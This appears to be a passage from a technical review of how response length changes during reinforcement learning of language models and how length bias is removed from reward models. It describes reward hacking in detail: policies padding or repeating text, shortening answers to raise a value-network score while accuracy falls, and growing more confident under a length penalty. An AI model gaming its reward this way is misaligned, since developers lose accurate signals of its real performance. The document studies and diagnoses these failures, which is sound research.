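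When an answer is cut off at the length cap, we don't know how long it would have been. If many answers reach the cap, the recorded mean understates how much the model would have written. A fall in the share of truncated answers also distinguishes a model that has learned to finish its answers from one that has become briefer in general.

Finally, measuring length on a fixed set of problems, with unchanged sampling settings, removes the effects of batch order and of filters that discard solved problems. The length cap should be higher in these tests than in training. Plesner and colleagues did much the same every 10 or 20 training steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 90 problems with a cap of 8,192 tokens, twice the training cap. The same set-up could provide all three measurements with little extra work.

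Together, they help narrow down the cause of a change.

| What changes | What stays the same | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length falls and the success rate rises | Length of right and of wrong answers to each problem | More of the answers are right, and right answers are shorter |
| Mean length and the share of truncated answers fall | Median length | Fewer answers run on to the cap |
| Length in the training batches | Length on the fixed problems | The selection or order of training problems |
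| Right and wrong answers to the same problems both grow | The gap between them | A habit that the model learned on other problems |

To confirm that a factor caused average length to change direction, researchers would need to change only that factor. For example, they could train twice from a checkpoint just before the turning point, once with the original length cap and once with a higher one. If length changed direction only under the original cap, and the result held across random seeds, the cap would be the likely cause.

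## When a change in length is exploitation of the reward

Answers can get longer or shorter because the policy is exploiting the reward, but the same length curve can have other causes. The policy may have learned to solve more problems by working through them in more detail. The loss formula may weight long and short answers differently, which changes length without raising the reward. Or the policy may have drifted into a pattern, such as restating the question, that affects neither its reward nor its accuracy. This drift is harmless apart from the compute it uses.

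| Cause | Reward depends on length when correctness is fixed | Measured reward outruns real success | What undoes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful reasoning | No | No | Forcing answers back to the old length, which lowers accuracy |
| Artefact of the loss | No | No | Changing how the loss weights responses |
| Harmless drift | No | No | Forcing answers back to the old length, at no cost in accuracy |
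| Exploitation | Usually | Yes | Repairing the reward |

### Three tests

Comparing right answers to a problem with each other, and wrong answers with each other, holds correctness fixed. If length still affects the score, the policy can gain reward by changing length alone. A sound right-or-wrong checker does not allow this, but the reward that Singhal and colleagues computed from a token count depends only on length. Even when a reward depends on length, the policy may not have exploited it.

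Better evidence comes from comparing the training reward with an independent measure of success. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) made this comparison on a task in which a model has to work out a general rule, using a lenient verifier that accepted certain shortcuts and a stricter one that did not. When the model trained on the lenient verifier's reward, that reward kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off. After 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum of 10. When the model trained on the stricter reward, the two scores stayed together. In the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judgments made without rubrics were the independent measure.

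The independent measure has to match what the developers want. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model only for choosing the right label. The model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, which the paper calls reward hacking. That description is fair if moderators need the explanations. If they need only the labels, the shorter answers are an improvement, unless accuracy on new cases suffers.

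The most direct test for exploitation is to change only how the reward depends on length and train again. If exploitation caused the change in length, the change should stop or reverse. Holding length steady can also show whether the lost or added text matters. On tasks without checkable answers, where reasoning had shrunk to about 10 tokens, Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept it longer. The model still only matched one trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the longer reasoning probably contributed little.

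Exploitation can also change length when the reward doesn't favour length. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus for answers whose tokens had a high average probability under a reference model. Repetitive text is very predictable, so the policy learned to write it. The typical probability of a token rose from about 0.22 to 0.51, and answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Response quality, measured separately, fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

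### A value network as the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied versions of all three tests to one reward in *Unlocking the Critic*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, using supervised examples and then PPO with an ordinary answer checker. They then froze the value network, which had learned to predict whether an answer would be correct, and continued training the policy with the network's score at the last token as the only reward. They call the method reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO) because this stage needs no answer checker.

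The frozen network scored a right answer above a wrong one about 96% of the time across all problems, and about 84% of the time when both answers were to the same problem. But it also gave longer answers lower scores. Over 16,384 answers, the average score fell from 0.88 in the shortest tenth to 0.13 at the length cap. Much of this drop was justified, since accuracy also fell, from 92% to 14%. But the average score still fell before the cap among right answers alone, from 0.92 to 0.61, and among wrong answers alone, from 0.37 to 0.17. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

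A good forecast of whether an answer is correct can score correct long answers below correct short ones. If short attempts succeed 80% of the time and long ones 40%, a network whose only input is length should predict 0.8 and 0.4, so a correct long answer would score 0.4 lower than a correct short one. If the forecast is then used as the reward, the policy can raise its reward by shortening its answers without getting more of them right.

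When Li, Li and colleagues trained on the raw score, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation accuracy fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. Meanwhile, the average score went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it. This is clear exploitation because the reward was higher for short answers, the policy shortened its answers, and the reward rose as accuracy fell.

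That run used an earlier policy and value network and a cap of 8,192 tokens. Li, Li and colleagues then did four runs with the final policy and value network and a cap of 5,120 tokens, changing only how strongly they corrected the score for length. For right and wrong answers separately, they measured how far scores in each length range lay above or below average, then averaged the two deviations to get the correction. Subtracting this correction from the score removes some of the effect of length but keeps the gap between right and wrong answers. The table gives the strength of the correction as its spread within a group of eight answers, divided by the average score gap between right and wrong answers.

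| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy, AIME 2026 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The starting policy scored 21.2% on these problems, and PPO with the answer checker peaked at 25.0%. Accuracy fell from its peak in every run, and three of the four runs ended below the starting policy. The benchmark has only 30 problems and the runs lasted for different numbers of steps, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The results for length are more convincing, because the direction of the change in length reversed as the correction grew stronger, while the problems, the starting policy and the training settings stayed the same.

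The full correction probably lengthened answers because it overcompensated for length in wrong answers. It gave the longest tenth of answers 0.237 more than the shortest tenth, almost as much as the average gap of 0.256 between right and wrong answers. With a similar correction, the correlation between score and length was still negative among right answers (−0.26) but had become positive among wrong ones (+0.22), so a policy could raise its reward by making its wrong answers longer.

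### Why a threshold closes the channel

The final version of RFPO turns the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward,

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1, & v-b(L)>\tau\\ 0, & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the network's score, $b(L)$ the correction for an answer of length $L$, and $\tau$ a threshold. Li, Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5215, so that the share of rewarded answers matched the true success rate in a sample of 512.

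Suppose that shortening a correct answer raises its corrected score from 0.80 to 0.90. A continuous reward rises by 0.10, whereas the thresholded reward is 1 either way. The thresholded reward is constant among answers well above the threshold, and also among those well below it, so it does not covary with length within either group. A change in length can increase the reward only for answers near the threshold.

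In three runs with this reward, length stayed within 13% of its starting value for at least 310 steps, even though the correction was stronger (91%) than in any of the four runs with the continuous reward. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the answer checker and 40.0% for the starting policy. Training was more stable than with the continuous reward but did not reach as high a peak.

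A threshold doesn't work as well without the correction. With a threshold of 0.6 on the raw score, answers shrank by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points, presumably because shortening borderline answers raised their scores above the threshold. Even with both the threshold and the correction, some exploitation probably remained. The share of rewarded answers was at most 1 point above the true success rate at the start, but about 5 points above it by step 300. The policy was increasingly writing wrong answers that the network accepted, and a length curve would not have shown this.

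### Restated answers as a warning sign

Response length was a poor indicator of when the damage began in the continuous run with the strongest correction. Li, Li and colleagues examined 256 training answers at each of several checkpoints and counted how many times each answer stated its conclusion.

| | Step 1 | Step 110 (peak accuracy) | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 3,812 | 4,556 | 5,107 |
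| Statements of the answer, per response | 1.8 | 4.1 | 67.9 |
| Responses that never finish their reasoning | 25% | 36% | 91% |

Across checkpoints, the number of restatements correlated more strongly with validation accuracy (−0.87) than length did (−0.51). Length rose both while accuracy improved and while it declined. It also had little room to grow after accuracy peaked, because answers were already close to the 5,120-token cap. Between steps 110 and 250, mean length rose by only 12%, while restatements increased about sixteenfold. These correlations come from a single run, and counting restatements might not reveal other kinds of exploitation.

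Other measures that could plausibly have revealed the damage did not. Verbatim repetition stayed at or below 1% because the policy kept varying its wording. The success rate on the training problems was higher at the end (49.6%) than at the start (43.0%), and the raw score stayed within 0.075 of it. The reward was the raw score plus a correction that favoured long answers, so the reward could rise as answers approached the cap. The decline was visible only on separate problems with a limit of 12,288 tokens.

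A run capped at 1,024 tokens shows even more clearly why an independent measure needs a generous limit. Success on training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3% as the policy got better at answering within the cap, but its mathematics got worse, with validation accuracy under the higher limit falling from 49.1% to 39.1%.

### Rewards that pay for length

Some developers reward length deliberately, hoping to encourage more thorough reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) rewarded short correct answers more than long ones and penalized long wrong answers less than short ones, so that the model would think longer when it was unlikely to be right. But on a problem the model cannot solve, it can raise this reward only by writing more.

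After enough training, a Llama model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating text. It used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches. Penalising repeated word sequences shortened the answers and improved benchmark results, which is good evidence that the repetition had not been helping. The repetition was worse when training accuracy was low, as we would expect if the incentive comes from unsolved questions.

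*Chart-RVR* (2025) describes similar behaviour in a model that answers questions about charts. The model sometimes earned its length reward by filling its reasoning with line breaks or repeated text, and training could then collapse. Giving half of the reward at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold made length grow more gradually. The reward also dropped to zero if an answer contained more than five line breaks in a row.

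*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried a simpler formula,

$$R=\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\pm1,$$

with plus for right answers and minus for wrong ones, where $L_{\max}$ is the length limit. A right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one of the same length. A policy that lengthened every answer from half the limit to nearly the full limit would gain about 0.5 points, enough to outweigh a loss of up to 25 percentage points in accuracy. In training, answers did grow and accuracy fell, partly because fewer answers finished within the limit. A reward for words such as "wait" and "verify", capped at 20 of them, also lengthened answers but did not reduce accuracy in the same way.

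Rewards for length do not always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy rewarded for writing at least three lines of reasoning. It averaged 6.1 lines on grade-school problems, although lines beyond the third earned no extra reward. Right answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and more of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The paper concludes that simple padding is unlikely. But a policy that padded right and wrong answers equally could produce the same pattern, so comparing answers to the same questions before and after training would be a better test.

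A bonus for unusual length can also counteract exploitation. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, studied test-time training, in which a model trains on problems without known answers by treating its own most common answer as correct. The model can therefore raise its reward by making its answers more uniform. With the ordinary method, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME25 fell from 7.8% to 3.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 31.6% to 17.6%.

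Their own method adds a bonus on problems where at least 60% of the answers agree. For an answer of length $L$ that matches the majority, the bonus is

$$0.05\times\min\!\left(\frac{|L-\mu|}{\sigma},\,2\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of such answers. They compared the method with and without this bonus.

| | With length bonus | Without |
|---|---|---|
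| Mean tokens, later in training | 1,500–2,500 | about 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of length | 1,200–1,400 | 600–800 |
| AIME24 accuracy | 20.1% | 13.7% |
| AIME24, solved at least once in 16 attempts | 39.0% | 28.6% |

Li, Shan and colleagues attribute the shrinking length and spread to the model settling on short, templated answers. The large differences in accuracy suggest that the model lost something useful. However, the bonus may have raised average length as well as variety in length. If nine answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 3,000, the long one earns a bonus of 0.1 and each of the others about 0.017. Lengths often have a long upper tail like this, so a bonus that looks symmetrical can favour long answers. Holding mean length steady would show whether variety alone explains the differences in accuracy.

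### Hacking or inefficiency?

A reward based only on whether the answer is right gives no credit for length, but researchers still disagree about why answers often grow under it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts repetitive thoughts and useless self-correction in reasoning models as verbosity hacking. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use "hacking" only for learned rewards. They attribute the growth under verifiable rewards to inefficiency, because the model writes much more than it needs to for a slightly better chance of being right.

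Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "exploitation". With a sound checker, extra text can raise the reward only by making right answers more likely. A policy that writes far more for a small gain is wasteful, but it exploits the reward only if there is a flaw in the checker or in another term of the reward. The survey describes the problem as worst when a reward model favours dense logical steps, which is a flaw in a learned reward.

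Rewards calculated by a fixed formula can have such flaws too. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video, using a reward that compared its list of words with a reference list. Listing more words raised the chance of a match, and the reward did not penalize extra synonyms, so the model exploited it by writing long lists.

The results of Li, Lou and colleagues fit their account better for learned rewards than for verifiable ones. When they trained Qwen3-4B with a reward model, its AlpacaEval answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard, its answers doubled in length but its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, so the independent measures disagreed even for a learned reward.

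With a verifiable reward, GRPO changed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B as follows.

| Benchmark | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13,213 → 11,079 | 52.4% → 57.1% |
| AMC23 | 6,385 → 7,256 | 89.8% → 90.3% |
| MATH-500 | 3,994 → 5,006 | 92.1% → 92.1% |

The AMC23 result fits the pattern of longer answers with a slightly higher success rate, although the half-point gain could easily be chance. On MATH-500, answers grew by 25% with no gain in accuracy, which looks more like drift. The paper's training objective does not divide by response length, so the artefact caused by that division is unlikely to explain the growth if the code matches the formula. On AIME24, answers became shorter and more accurate.

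Yeo and colleagues describe a case of drift that became harmful only when answers reached the token limit. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and no length term, answers from two models grew until they reached the limit of 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell, at times almost to zero, because many answers never finished. The reward fell along with accuracy, so the policy was not exploiting it. The growth was also not a small improvement that took many extra tokens.

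In another run by Yeo and colleagues, answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B got shorter and then longer again, without exceeding their original length. As the answers lengthened, the policy moved closer to the base model. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the base model caused the lengthening, rather than the policy learning to reason at greater length.

Researchers could settle the empirical part of the dispute by comparing an early and a late checkpoint from the same run. On each problem, they would let the late policy reason only for as long as the early one did, then make it answer. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the extra reasoning was useful, a small drop inefficiency, and no drop either drift or an artefact of the loss. However, stopping a model early can also lower accuracy by interrupting reasoning that it would have arranged differently to fit a shorter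 limit. As a cross-check, researchers could delete only the repeated passages and let the model continue, much as Feng and colleagues did with failed lines of reasoning.

If the extra text is useless, training again with the loss divided by a constant instead of by response length would help separate an artefact of the loss from a habit. Testing for reward exploitation requires a stricter check than the one used in training, such as hidden tests for a program or a step-by-step check of a proof. If the training reward rises between the two checkpoints but the score on the stricter check does not, the policy is exploiting the reward. Removing the flaw in the reward and training again would then show whether exploitation had caused the extra length.

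## Removing length from learned rewards, and what the model exploits instead

The simplest way to stop a learned reward from favouring long answers is to subtract a fixed amount for every token, so that the corrected reward is $r'=r-\lambda L$. A single value of $\lambda$ has to suit every prompt and every length. If it is too small, some of the bias remains, and if it is too large, the reward favours short answers. Most newer methods try to estimate the effect of length from data.

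### Estimating the effect of length and subtracting it

In 2024 Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two outputs, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). Both outputs share the same network, and training fits their sum to annotators' choices:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w)+r_L(x,y_w)-r_Q(x,y_l)-r_L(x,y_l)\big).$$

Further terms in the loss push $r_L$ towards a high correlation with length and $r_Q$ towards none. Developers then discard $r_L$ and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues did with PPO. The separation can remove too much of the reward's dependence on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that, in tests by Bu and colleagues, the two-output design more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. The separation can also remove too little, because an ordinary correlation measures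 only a straight-line relationship. A reward that rises up to 100 tokens and falls afterwards can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it.

Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the reward model as it is and corrects only its scores. It takes the scores and lengths of many answers. For each answer, it fits a line to the scores of the answers closest to it in length, giving less weight to distant ones and to outliers. These local fits join up into a curve $\hat r(L)$, the typical score at each length, and the corrected reward is

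$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat r(L).$$

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the curve with a small neural network and then retrain the reward model to stop following it. Their method has three stages:

1. They fit an ordinary reward model to annotators' choices, bias included.
2. They train a small network $f$, which receives only the length of an answer, to correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
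3. They retrain the reward model on annotators' choices with an added penalty, $|\rho(r,f(L))|$, for any remaining correlation between its scores and the curve. Every eight steps they switch between updating the reward model and updating $f$, so the curve keeps tracking whatever dependence on length is left.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

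The table shows results for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 30,000 pairs of Anthropic's dialogues. The last two rows describe policies trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones. The win rate is against the policy before DPO, with a statistical correction for length.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Fitted curve |
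|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all test pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy where annotators chose the longer answer | 80.7% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy where annotators chose the shorter answer | 56.9% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Mean tokens after DPO | 254 | 244 | 174 |
| Length-controlled win rate after DPO | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% |

Annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 65% and the corrected one in about 57%, so the correction removed little beyond the model's exaggeration of the annotators' preference. With Gemma2-9B, the share fell from about 69% to 54%, which may be a mild overcorrection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, in which case zero correlation between reward and length is the wrong target.

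DPO is also a weak test of a corrected reward. The reward model only relabelled 8,000 existing pairs, so the policy could not generate new answers and learn which ones scored highly. Zhao and colleagues also tried best-of-8 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of eight answers, and their method again had the best length-controlled win rates. They left out PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings.

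### Changing what the reward model learns from

Another approach adds training pairs that make length uninformative. Kim, Oh and Lee's *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2026) uses pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. The paper reports that policies trained with the resulting reward write more concise answers.

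The earlier example shows why this can work. Annotators chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, which gave it a score advantage of $\ln(60/40)\approx0.405$. Suppose developers add 100 pairs of equally good answers with the same difference in length, and label the longer one as better in half of them. The longer answer now wins 110 of 200 pairs, and its advantage falls to $\ln(110/90)\approx0.20$. With 900 added pairs instead of 100, it would fall to 0.04. The two answers in each added pair have the same content, so length is the only difference the reward model can fit, and the labels push its effect towards zero.

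The method depends on rewriting answers so that only their length changes, which is hard to do, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' wordier answers showed. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related method that avoids rewriting. Developers pair each prompt with answers written for other prompts, and a rule marks those answers as the losers, so losers come in all lengths. But a reward model can identify these losers by their irrelevance alone, so it might learn to reject irrelevant answers and still prefer longer ones among the relevant answers.

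Sometimes length really does matter, because the user asked for a particular length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues address this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2026). Their reward model compares two prompts for one answer, instead of two answers to one prompt. Let $x$ be a prompt and $x^-$ the same prompt with a length instruction that answer $y$ breaks. Training raises

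$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x^-,y)\big).$$

For example, a 200-word answer should score lower once the prompt asks for at most 150 words. The answer is the same in both cases, so a general preference for long answers cannot help the model tell them apart. Cai, Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to reward models and to policies trained with DPO.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another* corrects a finished reward model by editing its internal representation. Before producing a score, the reward model represents an answer as a list of numbers, the vector $h$. The researchers collected these vectors for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction $p$ associated with wordiness. The correction removes that direction from every new answer's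 vector:

$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, $r=w\cdot h$, the corrected score is $r-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. When $w\cdot p$ is positive, the score rises with wordiness and the correction lowers the scores of wordy answers; when it is negative, the correction raises them. Nobody therefore needs to know the direction of the bias beforehand.

Newer reward models may already penalise length. *One Bias After Another* gave five reward models a choice between a right and a wrong answer to mathematics questions from GSM8K. The right answers averaged 171 words in their concise version and 477 in their wordy one, and the wrong answers averaged 184. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the right answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was wordy, so they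 sometimes picked a concise wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the paper interprets the result as overcorrection.

Removing the direction significantly narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on concise answers. The evidence for this method comes from ranking and selecting existing answers, not from training a policy on the corrected reward.

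Removing a direction also reduced the reward model's penalty for expressions of uncertainty, but not its preference for answers that agree with the user or for the writing style of particular models. The researchers suggest that such features are entangled with signs of quality and with each other.

### Corrections that work across prompts but not within them

*Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested two of these methods, post-hoc calibration and direction removal, on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The tests used 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 problems from GSM8K.

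By the usual measure, which pools the answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within each prompt, averaged over prompts. The win rates compare the answers chosen with and without the correction, after a statistical adjustment for length.

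| | DeBERTa | Allen AI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| AlpacaEval, calibration | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| AlpacaEval, direction removed | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, uncorrected | 0.297 | 0.030 | 0.022 | −0.005 | −0.024 |
| GSM8K, calibration | 0.015 | 0.146 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.074 |
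| GSM8K, direction removed | −0.005 | 0.001 | −0.007 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, calibration | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, direction removed | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

On AlpacaEval, calibration reversed the sign of the correlation between reward and length for all three Skywork models, and it made three of the five models depend more strongly on length. On GSM8K, it gave all four newer models a clear preference for long answers, which they had barely favored before.

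This is probably because length and score are related differently in the pooled data than within a single prompt. Suppose each extra token adds 0.001 to the score within any one prompt, but the pooled curve rises by 0.004 per token because prompts that call for long answers tend to score higher. Subtracting this curve removes the pooled relationship but leaves a slope of −0.003 within each prompt, so the corrected score penalizes length three times as strongly as the original rewarded it. Mathematics problems may produce the reverse error, because harder problems have longer answers and lower scores. The pooled curve then slopes down, and subtracting it rewards length.

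The uncorrected figures also qualify the finding that newer reward models are overcorrected. On AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models still slightly favoured longer answers, and only the Allen AI model favoured shorter ones. A reward model can evidently penalise padding in a mathematics solution and still favour a longer reply to an open-ended request, so applying the same correction to all prompts may fix the bias on one kind of prompt and worsen it on the other.

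Direction removal did better, raising the AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five models. But the comparison was not neutral, because *Reward Bias Substitution* and *One Bias After Another* share their two lead authors, who were testing their own method against someone else's. They ran calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each model. Direction removal also had an advantage because they estimated the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt. Calibration might improve if developers subtracted each prompt's average score and length before fitting the curve, but the re-test did not include that version.

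The effects on quality were mostly small. Calibration moved the AlpacaEval win rate by less than two points either way, and the largest drop in GSM8K accuracy was from 71.5% to 67.9%, with the Allen AI model. Both corrections made that model's AlpacaEval selections worse, perhaps because its preference for shorter answers had helped there.

### When a length penalty made a model less accurate

The central experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a policy. The researchers used GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback and a Skywork reward model. The reward was

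$$r'=r-\lambda\,\frac{L}{100},$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the highest setting, each token cost 0.08 points. Each run lasted 600 updates, with four answers per prompt and a cap of 256 tokens, and the researchers repeated every setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, each policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The last row of the table gives the chance that a right answer received a higher stated probability than a wrong one, so 50% would mean that the stated probabilities were uninformative.

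| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answer given higher confidence than wrong | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers as intended and did not affect MMLU scores, but the model answered far fewer factual questions correctly and became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes, not reinforcement learning in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this pattern, in which correcting one bias moves the policy along another feature that also misleads the reward.

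The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. A fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of those points, and a rise in confidence for the other 4. Describing the result as a shift from length to confidence therefore understates the loss of accuracy.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without the penalty. The researchers did not count refusals, which would also lower accuracy, but they argue that an increase in refusals is unlikely.

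With $\lambda=4$, the penalty roughly cancelled the length drift caused by training, so answers ended close to their original length, and the harm was too small to distinguish from chance. With $\lambda=8$, answers ended 22 tokens shorter than before training, and the harm was clear. This suggests that undoing length drift may be much safer than making answers shorter than they were before training, although four seeds per setting are too few to rule out harm from the milder penalty.

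### Why penalising length discourages hedging

Expressing doubt makes an answer longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" uses about ten more tokens than "The answer is", which lowers the reward by 0.8 points at $\lambda=8$. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that models write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate more. The shorter answers in a group will therefore often be the more confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

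Reward models also tend to penalize expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the right answer was the one that expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A length penalty removes any advantage that a careful qualification gained by making the answer longer, but it leaves the bias against doubt in place.

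The covariance rule makes the mechanism more precise, because it applies to any feature of an answer and not only to its length. For a feature $\phi$, such as how confident an answer sounds, adding the penalty $-cL$ to the reward changes the effect of a small step of size $\eta$ on the feature's average by

$$-\eta\,c\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,L).$$

If more confident answers tend to be shorter, length and confidence have a negative covariance, so a length penalty raises confidence. Suppose the standard deviations are 50 tokens for length and 0.1 for confidence, and the correlation is −0.3, which gives a covariance of −1.5. With a penalty of 0.08 per token and a step of 0.1, answers become 20 tokens shorter on average and average confidence rises by 0.012.

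This formula does not include the effect of confidence on the reward model's scores. Even if there is no such effect, a length penalty can make a policy more confident because the policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident. To find out whether the reward model adds to the increase, the researchers suggest measuring how its scores vary with stated confidence among answers of the same length. They did not do this for the trained policies.

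Confidence may not be the only side effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Miao and colleagues, who trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO with a fixed length penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the models had begun to refuse too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not measure refusals against a run without the penalty, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

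The model may also exploit agreement with the user. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the policies did not become significantly more likely to change an answer when a user questioned it. The untrained model already did so 72% of the time, leaving limited room for an increase.

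### Why a fixed dataset cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it agrees with annotators. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such test can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even when the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy, so they look identical on the dataset. Each answer has three features: length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction subtracts length. The features are uncorrelated in the dataset, but their correlations in the starting policy's answers vary from case to case.

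The penalty for drifting from the starting policy has strength $\beta$. If the features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, training on a reward with coefficients $c$ shifts their averages by exactly $\Sigma c/\beta$. Subtracting length from the reward therefore shifts average confidence by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{confidence}, \text{length})/\beta$ and average quality by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{length})/\beta$. The cases below use $\beta=1$ and features scaled to a standard deviation of one.

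| Outcome of the correction | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Improvement with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The dataset, the learned reward, the corrected reward and the true reward are the same in all four rows, so any score a developer can compute from them is also the same, even though quality rises in two cases and falls in the other two. Adding more answers or features to the dataset doesn't help, because quality depends on how the features occur together in the policy's own answers.

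The published proof uses positive correlations between length and the second feature, and the table reverses their sign to match the GRPO experiment. With the original signs, the correction lowers the second feature, so the policy exploits it less. The paper still counts this as substitution because its definition includes any increase or decrease in an untargeted misleading feature. The proof works with either sign, but under this definition "substitution" does not necessarily mean that another bias has grown.

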